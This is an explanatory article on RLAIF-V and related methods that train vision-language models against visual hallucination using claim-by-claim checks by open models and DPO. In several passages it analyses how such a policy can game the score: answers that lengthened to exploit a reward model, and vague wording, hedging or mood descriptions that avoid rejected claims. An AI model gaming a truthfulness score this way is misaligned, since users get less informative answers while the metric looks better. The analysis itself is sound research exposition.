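# Checking claims with open models to reduce visual hallucination

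## Visual hallucination and training on preferences

Vision-language models, which many papers call multimodal large language models (MLLMs), take images and text as input and write text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and read out signs. These models often state things that the image does not support, which researchers call visual hallucinations.

One way to reduce visual hallucination is to train a model on automated checks of its own answers. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims, an openly available vision-language model checks each claim against the image, and training pushes the answering model toward answers with fewer rejected claims. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a complete training method on this idea in *RLAIF-V* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and published a revised version at the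 computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM-V*, used the method in a released model small enough to run on a phone. They write that hallucination limits the use of such models in autonomous driving and assistance for visually impaired people.

### What counts as a visual hallucination

An object error adds something that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, when the photograph has no bench. An attribute error gives an object the wrong property, and a relation error misstates how objects are arranged. *GLSim* (2025) illustrates the first with a blue car described as "a red car" and the second with a cat described as on the table when it is under it. A text-reading error misreports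 writing in the image, such as when an answer says that a sign welcomes visitors to Dallas but the sign welcomes them to Houston.

The boundaries between these types vary from paper to paper. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, sorts errors into object category, attribute and relation, and most later schemes are similar except in how they treat counting errors. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies a wrong number of cars as an attribute error, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) classifies it as an object error. This choice affects many errors. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false passages in model answers, and 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions; the rest were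 miscellaneous. Positions and numbers together make up more than a third, so an "attribute error rate" in one paper may cover quite different mistakes from the same rate in another.

The word "support" is harder to apply than the categories are. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer infers an airport in Houston. The trained model named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the large sign gives the airport's name. The paper presents this as an example of a more helpful answer. But Houston has more than one airport, and the slogan doesn't show which one this is. On a strict reading, the name is a hallucination even if it is correct, unless something else in the picture identifies the airport. People and models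 that check answers claim by claim often have to make judgments like this.

Leaving something out does not count as hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries, and cite earlier research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they cared more about correctness or coverage (how much of the image a caption mentions). The distinction matters for training because a model can lower its hallucination rate just by writing less.

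### How researchers measure it

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions, is the oldest measure still in use. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human labels for 80 kinds of object. A program picks the object words out of a caption, maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each object against the image's labels and human-written captions. The per-instance score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. The per-sentence score is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object. The bench caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, one of them hallucinated, so its per-instance score is 0.33 and its per-sentence score is 1.

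Object HalBench applies the same idea to long image descriptions. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues worded the request for a detailed description in eight different ways to make the results more stable. They report a response-level rate, the percentage of answers that contain any hallucinated object, and a mention-level rate, the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated. Neither rate includes other errors, such as a wrong colour or a misread sign.

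*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests for more than object hallucination and doesn't use a language model as grader. The benchmark has 1,004 images and two parts. In the first, the model describes the image, and a program computes CHAIR and a coverage score, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. The second part consists of yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, and is scored by accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. The relation questions ask only whether two objects are in direct contact. The RLAIF-V experiments use only the yes/no part, so their AMBER figures measure how well a model answers short questions, not how truthfully it describes images.

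The other three benchmarks depend on a reader's judgement:

- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types, which they chose because an early LLaVA model (LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models) hallucinated on them. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer for hallucination and informativeness, using a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer.
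- MHumanEval, from the RLHF-V work, takes 50 samples from Object HalBench and the 96 from MMHal-Bench, and people mark the hallucinations in the answers. The usual figure is the share of answers with at least one.
- RefoMB, from the RLAIF-V work, has 120 images and 360 instructions. GPT-4 reads a written description of the image, 706 words long on average, and compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model. The trustworthiness win rate reflects which answer has fewer hallucinations, the overall win rate also takes in helpfulness, and 50% means level with GPT-4V.

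### Training on preference pairs

Visual hallucination comes partly from the word patterns that language models learn. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a caption that wrongly adds a fork to a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to correct this. It trains the model to reproduce good answers written by people or programs that do not know what the model can recognize in the image. Sun and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to guess. Ordinary fine-tuning also includes no examples of wrong answers labeled as wrong.

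Preference training supplies that label. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ (here an image and a question), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with the letters standing for "win" and "lose". To turn such pairs into a training signal, researchers usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers the first of two answers then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

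$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward that is higher by 1 gives about 73%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs. They then train the answering model, or policy, to earn high reward while staying close to where it started:

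$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

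Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

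$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can read off the two models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss:

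$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w) - \rho(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over that set, and the logarithms are natural. The log-ratio $\rho$ compares an answer's probability under the current policy with its probability at the start.

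For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the RLAIF-V experiments, the loss before training is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the policy equals the reference model and both log-ratios are 0. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the logistic function is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. The pair's weight in the update has also fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, since DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or only weakly. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. To reach 90% confidence in the labelled preference, the gap between the log-ratios has to grow to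 about 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only to about 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Two properties of this loss matter for hallucination. First, it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 also give 0.474, even though both answers have become less probable than before. Second, it contains no information about why one answer was preferred. It uses the probability of the whole answer, so if the preferred answers tend to be longer, or come from a model with a distinctive style, the policy learns length and style along with truthfulness. In the RLHF-V work, Yu and colleagues split the difference between two answers into the behaviour people actually prefer, shallow features that tend to occur with it, and random variation in wording. What the policy learns therefore depends heavily on who labels the pairs and how.

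### Feedback from people and from GPT-4V

In 2023, Sun and colleagues collected the first human preferences for reducing visual hallucination. Crowdworkers compared two answers and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, at $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. The reward model trained on these choices was easy to exploit, and during reinforcement learning the policy's answers grew longer instead of more truthful. Sun and colleagues gave the reward model human-written captions of the image, which helped, and added a penalty for length.

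Later the same year, RLHF-V replaced ranking with correction. Long answers tend to have different faults in different places, and annotators often could not agree on which of two was better overall. Yu and colleagues therefore had the annotators rewrite only the hallucinated passages. The original answer became the rejected half of the pair and the corrected one the preferred half, which minimizes differences in style. They gathered corrections for 1,400 prompts; answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. They also modified DPO to give words in corrected passages more weight than the words around them. The method uses human effort efficiently, but a person still has to look at every image and read every answer.

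In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with GPT-4V. They drew about 80,000 instructions from existing datasets and had each one answered by four models picked at random from a pool of 12. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. They treated the answer with the higher average rating as the preferred one and dropped ties. They then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, on the resulting dataset, VLFeedback, and named the trained model Silkie.

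This design has weaknesses as a remedy for hallucination. Because it averages ratings, an answer with an invented detail can still win on helpfulness. The pool mixes models with very different styles and includes GPT-4V, which rated its own answers highest. Li and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. In a first check, human annotators agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a revised account of the same project, reports 76% agreement on 200 comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. Both checks concerned overall quality, so they show little about how well GPT-4V spots a false detail.

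### Why use open models as labelers

Yu and colleagues give two reasons in RLAIF-V for moving away from GPT-4V. The first is cost, which is a weaker reason than it looks. The VLFeedback team paid about $0.004 per instruction for GPT-4V's ratings, or roughly $330 for all 82,400 instructions in the revised dataset. Collecting the data for the smaller RLAIF-V model, about 16,000 instructions, took 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Even at a dollar per processor-hour, that costs $384, more than the GPT-4V ratings. The comparison is rough because the 48 hours probably include writing the answers, and because GPT-4V rated four whole answers in one call, while checking them claim by claim would take many calls. Either kind of AI feedback is cheap compared with human labels, which cost 30 cents or more per comparison.

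The second and more important reason is that training on GPT-4V's ratings copies a stronger model's judgement into a weaker one. Yu and colleagues call this a "temporary solution" for closing the gap between them. It works as long as a stronger model exists, but it leaves open how developers could improve a model when there is no stronger one to learn from. GPT-4V also makes mistakes. Human annotators in the RLHF-V work found hallucinations in 45.9% of its answers, and Li and colleagues show cases in which it misjudged the image while rating other models' answers.

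RLAIF-V only partly escapes this objection. In one of its two main set-ups, an open labeler with 34 billion parameters checks the answers of a model with 7 billion, so a stronger model still teaches a weaker one. Only the other set-up, in which a 12-billion-parameter model checks its own answers, does without a stronger teacher. Both set-ups rely on open models of a generation that graded whole answers poorly, so Yu and colleagues split the answers into single claims to make the grading easier.

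## How RLAIF-V turns claim checks into training data

RLAIF-V builds preference pairs for DPO from the policy model's own answers. The policy answers the same question about an image several times, and the labeler checks the claims in each answer. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one in a pair. The main change Yu and colleagues made to this pipeline between the 2024 and 2025 versions was a filter on answer length.

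### Sampling the answers

Each round of training starts from a set of instructions, each consisting of an image and a prompt. The policy writes $n$ answers to each instruction, using the same decoding settings but a different random seed each time. Yu and colleagues do not give a value for $n$. In MiniCPM-V, Yao and colleagues drew 10 answers per instruction at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random and the answers more varied.

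Yu and colleagues call this deconfounded sampling. It is meant to keep DPO from teaching the policy another model's style along with truthfulness. Two answers that one model wrote under the same conditions come from the same probability distribution, so before anyone scores them, neither is more likely to be long, cautious or full of lists. Differences in style are random and average out over thousands of pairs.

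This argument holds only until scoring, which sorts the two answers into a winner and a loser, so they are no longer interchangeable. The winners have fewer rejected claims, as intended, but they also tend to share other traits that go with having few rejected claims. For example, they may be shorter, since a longer answer has more chances to include an error. Deconfounded sampling therefore removes differences in style between models, but not the differences that the scoring rule introduces.

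Yao and colleagues add efficiency as a second reason. DPO changes the probabilities of two particular texts, so it achieves little if the policy would hardly ever write either. The policy's own answers contain the mistakes it currently makes. Yu and colleagues support this point with the RLHF-V dataset, whose answers came from five models, none of them LLaVA 1.5 7B, the smaller of the two models they trained. Two of the five, Muffin and LLaVA 1.0, wrote two thirds of the answers. Across the eight question types of MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5's scores correlate at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's, so the models do badly on different types of question. This is weak evidence, because the correlations rest on eight averages of a dozen questions each.

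Sampling from the policy also has a drawback, because the pairs contain only what the policy can already write. If all 10 answers mention the same non-existent bench, every score falls by one and the ranking doesn't change. The method can therefore correct errors that the policy makes some of the time, but it does little to correct errors that the policy makes every time.

### Checking the claims

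A language model next rewrites each answer as a list of atomic claims, self-contained sentences that each state one fact. It leaves out subjective remarks. It also reads the question, because it can't turn a reply such as "Around 11:20" into a claim without knowing that the question was about a clock. Any mistake at this stage carries over into later stages.

To save time, Yu and colleagues trained a small model to split answers into claims and turn the claims into questions, since there are 160,000 answers to split if $n$ is 10. They had Llama 3 70B, a large open language model from Meta, produce 2,000 examples of each task, then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on them. Producing the examples took only 1.2 hours and the fine-tuning half an hour on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

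The small model then rewrites every claim as a question that someone can answer with yes or no. In Yu and colleagues' example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler receives the image and the question. It doesn't need to write out a verdict, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program can read these off directly. The claim score consists of two of them:

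$$s_c = (p_{\text{yes}},\; p_{\text{no}})$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability of "Yes" or "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$ is the probability of "No" or "no". The labeler rejects the claim if $p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$. This rule differs slightly from a threshold of one half because the labeler also assigns some probability to other words, so the two numbers need not add up to 1. For example, a claim with $p_{\text{yes}} = 0.30$ and $p_{\text{no}} = 0.35$ is rejected.

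Scoring the whole response instead demands much more of the labeler. For comparison, Yu and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the labeler grade an answer from 0 to 3: one point if it mentions no absent objects, one if all attributes and positions are right, and one if all relations are right. To grade a long description properly, the labeler has to find every statement in it, check each against the image and keep a tally. When claims are checked separately, the labeler only has to answer a short question about the picture for each one. The 0-to-3 scale is also coarse, because an answer with one invented object loses the same point as an answer with five.

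### From counts to preference pairs

For an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \#\{\,j : p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\}$$

The best possible score is 0. For each instruction, Yu and colleagues list all pairs of answers with unequal scores and mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Ten answers can form up to 45 such pairs. To save training time, they keep at most two pairs per instruction, picked at random, and they report that this reduces performance only slightly. The cap also prevents a few instructions with widely scattered scores from dominating the training set.

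Three made-up answers to one instruction show how the rule behaves.

| Answer | Claims | Rejected | Accepted | Score | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | −1 | 12.5% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 20% |
| C | 10 | 3 | 7 | −3 | 30% |

Counting produces two pairs, A over C and B over C. A and B tie, so they don't form a pair. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the share of claims that the labeler rejects, which keeps those two pairs and adds a third, A over B.

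Preferring A to C is hard to dispute, because both answers contain seven accepted claims and A has two fewer errors. Preferring B to C involves a trade-off, because B has two fewer errors but also three fewer accepted claims. Because the method counts only errors, A and B tie and the pair never reaches the training set, even though A contains nearly twice as many accepted claims and most people would prefer it.

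The share has a different fault, which is that adding safe statements improves it. If C added ten, such as that the photograph is in colour, its rejected share would fall from 30% to 15%. It would then rank above B, although its count of errors would still be three. Yu and colleagues chose the count after a comparison in which it led to less hallucination than the share.

DPO receives only two texts and a label showing which is preferred, so much of what the labeler found is lost. A over C has a gap of two rejected claims, but DPO treats it the same as a pair with a gap of one, which a single wrong verdict can create. DPO also has no record of which claims the labeler rejected, so training on A over C lowers the probability of C as a whole, including its seven accepted claims. The useful signal appears only across many pairs, because invented details are more common in rejected answers than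 in preferred ones. RLHF-V, by contrast, gave extra weight to the exact words its annotators had corrected.

### Why counting helps short answers, and the length filter

Suppose the labeler rejects each claim with a probability of 15%, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has 0.75 rejected claims on average, and one with ten claims has 1.5. The two answers are equally reliable per claim, but the five-claim answer has fewer rejections about 56% of the time and the ten-claim answer about 17% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Ties are discarded, so the shorter answer wins about three in four of the remaining pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO would teach the model to favor shorter answers.

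The 2024 version has no safeguard against this beyond sampling from a single model. In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues drop pairs whose preferred answer is "too short", until the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length. For example, the preferred answers in four pairs might be 2 words shorter than the rejected ones, 3 words longer, 1 word longer and 26 words shorter, which makes them 6 words shorter on average. Without the last pair, they are two thirds of a word longer on average, which is within the limit. In the example with three answers, the pair most likely to be dropped is B over C.

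Constraining the average length difference to zero can still leave a mild preference for brevity in the data. For example, if the winner is 2 words shorter in nine pairs and 18 words longer in a tenth, the differences average to zero, but the shorter answer wins nine times out of ten.

The filter also measures length in words, while the score depends on claims. Two 80-word answers can differ widely in how many checkable facts they state. Because the splitter leaves out opinions, a sentence about the mood of a scene adds length without risking a rejected claim, whereas a sentence about what people are wearing may lead to one. A policy could therefore reduce its rejected claims at the same length by writing more about atmosphere and less about objects. One of the sample answers that Yu and colleagues print fits this pattern. Asked for a thorough description of a truck full of people, RLAIF-V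 7B wrote that the scene "gives off a lively and vibrant vibe" and returned to the atmosphere at the end. GPT-4V's answer to the same request mentions a second vehicle, white clothing, trees and a fence. A single example can't show that the training caused the difference, but a length filter would not have prevented it.

### The loop, its settings and its cost

As DPO changes the policy, the answers in the preference dataset look less and less like what the policy now writes, a problem called distribution shift. Some of the old errors have gone, and others that the data never covered remain. Collecting new feedback after every update would solve this, but Yu and colleagues write in the 2024 version that it is costly and makes training unstable. They instead collect data with the current model, train on them, and repeat the process with the new model and new instructions.

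```
Inputs: policy M1, labeler L, instruction sets X1, X2, X3, X4

for i = 1 to 4:
    D = empty list of preference pairs
    for each instruction x in Xi:
        sample n answers from Mi (same x and settings, new seeds)
        for each answer y:
            split y into claims
            turn each claim into a yes/no question
            read p_yes and p_no from L for each question
            S(y) = -(number of claims with p_no > p_yes)
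        find all pairs with unequal scores; higher score = preferred
        add at most 2 of these pairs to D, picked at random
    drop pairs with too short a preferred answer from D
        until the mean length difference is under 1 word
    M(i+1) = result of training Mi on D with DPO

return M5
```

The pseudocode in the 2024 version returns $M_k$ after $k$ rounds, which would discard the last round of training. It presumably should return $M_{k+1}$.

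The labeler $L$ is the same in every round, so when OmniLMM 12B checks its own answers, the policy and labeler are the same model only in the first round. From the second round on, the original OmniLMM checks answers from a policy that training has already changed. If each round uses $M_i$ as the DPO reference model, $\beta$ restrains how far the policy moves within that round, but the policy can drift further over four rounds than it could in one.

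Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. In every round they trained for four epochs (full passes through the data) with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a batch size of 8. Each instruction yields at most two pairs, so a round has at most 8,000 pairs and takes at most 1,000 updates per epoch, or 4,000 in total. Ties and the length filter lower these figures.

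| | RLAIF-V 7B | RLAIF-V 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
| Labeler | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | OmniLMM 12B |
| Data collection | 48 hours | 50 hours |
| DPO training | 6 hours | 8 hours |

The times are for a machine with eight 80 GB A100 processors and add up to 432 processor-hours for the smaller model and 464 for the larger. Well over four fifths of that goes into making the data, because there are so many separate checks. With 10 answers per instruction and eight claims per answer, the labeler would have to answer 80 questions for each instruction, or 1.28 million over the four rounds. Yu and colleagues used two labelers, the version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B and a version of OmniLMM without earlier RLHF training. OmniLMM's lack of RLHF training matters for the claim that a model can improve on its own feedback, because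 an RLHF-trained labeler would have brought in outside preferences.

The instructions come from seven public datasets. MSCOCO and ShareGPT-4V have general images, MovieNet has images from films, and Google Landmarks v2 has photographs of well-known places. VQA v2, OKVQA and TextVQA contain questions about images. The OKVQA questions require outside knowledge, and the TextVQA questions require reading text in the image. Yu and colleagues added the prompts for long image descriptions from their RLHF-V work.

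Because of this mixture, claim checks do not all test the same thing. The labeler can check the colour of a car against the image, but to check the name of a landmark it has to recognize the place, and the image does not help with the year it was built. In the landmark cases, the labeler's answer depends on what it learned in training. The rejected-claim count therefore includes disagreements about general knowledge as well as visual hallucinations.

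The question datasets also tend to produce short answers. An answer with a single claim can only score 0 or −1, so single-claim answers form a pair only when the labeler accepts some of the sampled answers and rejects others. An instruction that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong yields no pairs.

Later models used the same method at different scales. For MiniCPM-V, Yao and colleagues used only 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. OmniLMM 12B was the labeler for the 2.8-billion-parameter MiniCPM-V 2.0, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B for the larger MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) extends the method to video, where its developers consider hallucination especially pronounced, and trains on image and video pairs together.

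### What the score leaves out

An answer loses points for false claims but gains none for true ones. "This is a photograph" gets the maximum score of 0, as does an answer with no factual claims, such as a refusal. An otherwise accurate description of twenty objects that gets one colour wrong scores −1 and ranks below both. Sampling limits this problem somewhat because the policy seldom writes such empty answers when asked for a description. The length filter also helps, but neither step rewards an answer for describing more of the image.

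The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer addresses the question. Suppose a user asks how many people are sitting at a table, and there are eight. "There are seven people" contains a false claim, while "There are several people" contains none, although it tells the user less. Vague wording therefore has an advantage, including in answers about colours, positions and names. Unlike the GPT-4V ratings used to train Silkie, the score measures only truthfulness, so RLAIF-V relies on the policy's existing tendencies to keep the answers useful.

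Each false claim lowers an answer's score by one point, whether it gets a shade of blue wrong or misstates the dosage on a medicine bottle. An error can lower the score further if the answer adds details to it. If a caption invents a bench, describes it as green and puts a woman on it, the splitter may produce three false claims from one mistake, while the misread dosage produces only one. An answer with a brief but serious error can therefore score higher than one that elaborates on a trivial error.

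Finally, the count doesn't reflect how sure the labeler is. Suppose for simplicity that $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ add up to 1 and that the labeler is well calibrated, so that claims with $p_{\text{yes}} = 0.55$ are true 55% of the time. An answer with four claims, all at 0.55, scores 0 because none are rejected, but on average 1.8 of its claims are false. An answer with three claims at 0.99 and one at 0.45 scores −1, although on average only 0.58 of its claims are false. The count therefore ranks the much less reliable answer higher.

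In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues tested a score that uses this information, the average of $p_{\text{yes}}$ over all claims. (They describe it as a mean, but the printed formula leaves out the division by the number of claims and would reward long answers.) The average is 0.55 for the first answer and 0.855 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. However, it requires calibrated probabilities, whereas the count only requires the labeler to give the correct response, "yes" or "no", the higher probability. Like the share, the average also rises when an answer adds safe statements. Yu and colleagues kept the count, and the 2025 version no longer mentions the average.

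## Tests of splitting answers into claims

In RLAIF-V, the labeler receives the image and the questions that a language model has made from an answer, but not the answer itself. A bad split can therefore change the answer's rejected-claim count even if the labeler interprets the image perfectly. Most research on splitting concerns text, where a program checks claims against documents, and results are mixed on whether splitting makes the checks more accurate. With images, the most detailed test found that splitting helped only slightly, and that it hurt when the model judged each claim separately.

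### What a good split requires

The usual requirements for splitting answers into claims come from work on text. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties of an atomic claim: it states a single fact, keeps the original meaning, is verifiable and makes sense without its context. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) adds that the claims together should cover everything in the original, and *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that they should not overlap. If the goal is to find factual errors, the claims should also leave out opinions.

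Suppose a model writes this caption: "A woman in a red coat is sitting on a bench next to a man who is holding a phone. He is not wearing a hat, and there is possibly a dog under the bench, which makes the scene feel cosy." In the photograph, the man is holding a paper cup, and the thing under the bench is a bag. The bench is on a railway platform, where another man is wearing a cap. Leaving the dog aside for now, a correct split produces exactly one false claim, that the man is holding a phone. Each of the following faults can change that count.

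| Requirement | Faulty split | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per claim | "A woman in a red coat is sitting next to a man who is holding a phone." | The labeler accepts the claim because most of it is right. |
| Clear references | "He is not wearing a hat." | The labeler looks at the man in the cap and rejects a true claim. |
| Nothing added | "The bench is in a park." | The caption loses a point for something it never said. |
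| Nothing lost | No claim about the phone | The only clear error goes uncounted. |
| No overlap | "The man is holding a phone." "There is a phone in the man's hand." | One error counts twice. |
| No opinions | "The scene is cosy." | The labeler disagrees about the mood, and the caption loses a point. |

The main argument for splitting is that a checker may accept a compound claim even when part of it is false. *CREDENCE* (2026), another work on text, describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh the evidence against a third, so that the checker accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its own errors, in claims that the splitter had left whole. Whether splitting solves the problem also depends on how the checker combines the separate verdicts. A majority vote would still accept two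 true parts and one false one, whereas RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims would include the false part.

There is no agreed size for a single claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, which could stay whole or be split into three claims about the medal, the venue and the date. It also cites a comparison in which different methods produced averages of between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography. The number of rejected claims therefore depends partly on how an answer is split. RLAIF-V uses one splitter throughout, which makes its counts more comparable, but they can still mislead if that splitter divides one answer more finely than another.

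Making references clear also conflicts with keeping claims small. "The man sitting next to the woman in the red coat is not wearing a hat" identifies the man, but it adds a claim about the color of the coat. If the coat were orange, the labeler might reject the whole statement even though the man has no hat. The same mistake could lower the score several times if other claims repeat the description.

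### RLAIF-V's prompts, negation and hedging

Yu and colleagues use two prompts. In the first, they ask a language model to list the facts as self-contained sentences, without opinions. In the second, they ask for each sentence to be rewritten as a yes/no question in the same tense, with nothing added. The question must keep any negative word, such as "not" or "no".

These instructions deal with references and opinions. They don't explicitly require one fact per sentence, full coverage or claims that don't overlap, and only the second prompt bans additions. The word "facts" is the model's only cue for the unstated requirements.

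The rule about negation makes the program less likely to count a true negative claim as false, but doesn't rule it out. Without the rule, "The man is not wearing a hat" could become "Is the man wearing a hat?" The labeler would correctly answer "no", and the program would count the true claim as false. With the rule, the question becomes "Is the man not wearing a hat?", and in English "no" can mean either that he isn't wearing one or that the claim is wrong. If the labeler uses "no" in the first sense, the program still counts the true claim as false. Training would then discourage correct statements about what is absent, such as "The street has no cars." *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by asking the model whether a given statement is true.

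Hedged claims are harder, and the prompts contain no rule for them. If the splitter turns the guess in the example into "There is a dog under the bench", the labeler rejects a claim the caption never made, and training discourages the policy from hedging. If the splitter keeps the word "possibly", almost any dark shape could justify a "yes", and the policy can avoid penalties by hedging everything. Dropping the guess because it isn't a fact creates the same incentive. A reader would want to know whether the shape could reasonably pass for a dog, which is a different question from whether a dog is there.

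RLAIF-V's small splitter learned both tasks from a larger Llama 3 model's examples, so it can also pick up how that model handles negation and hedging. Yu and colleagues do not report how accurate its splits are.

### Tests with images

FaithScore, from 2023, is an early claim-by-claim measure of truthfulness for vision-language models. It finds the parts of an answer that describe the image, turns them into atomic facts, and checks each fact against the image. The first step removes opinions before the split, whereas RLAIF-V does both in one prompt. The FaithScore paper reports that the measure correlates highly with human judgements of faithfulness. This supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show how well the splitting step works, because the correlation also depends on the checker, which can make up for some bad claims or misjudge good ones.

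Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, compared splitting with not splitting directly. They used SNLI-VE, a dataset that pairs photographs from Flickr with short sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the photograph supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open, which the dataset calls neutral. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, split the sentences without seeing the photographs, guided by four worked examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence. Two open vision-language models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, then judged the 17,901 test pairs in four ways:

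- They judged the whole sentence.
- They judged all the facts together, with an instruction to treat them as connected parts of one statement.
- They received the whole sentence and split it themselves before judging it.
- They judged each fact in a separate call. A fixed rule then combined the verdicts: "supported" if the photograph supported every fact, "contradicted" if it contradicted any, and otherwise "neutral".

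Vethiappan and colleagues tried each of these with two prompt styles. The simple style asked for a label and a short reason, while the structured style told the model to identify the relevant visual evidence before deciding. The table shows the best single result for the first three approaches, and then two ways of combining them.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 75.4% |
| Facts judged together | 75.7% |
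| Model splits the sentence itself | 76.5% |
| Majority vote over 12 predictions | 76.9% |
| Learned selection over the same 12 | 80.3% |

Splitting answers into claims by itself raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. The structured prompt style raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on facts judged together from 71.6% to 74.5%, but lowered InternVL3's accuracy on whole sentences from 75.2% to 72.3%.

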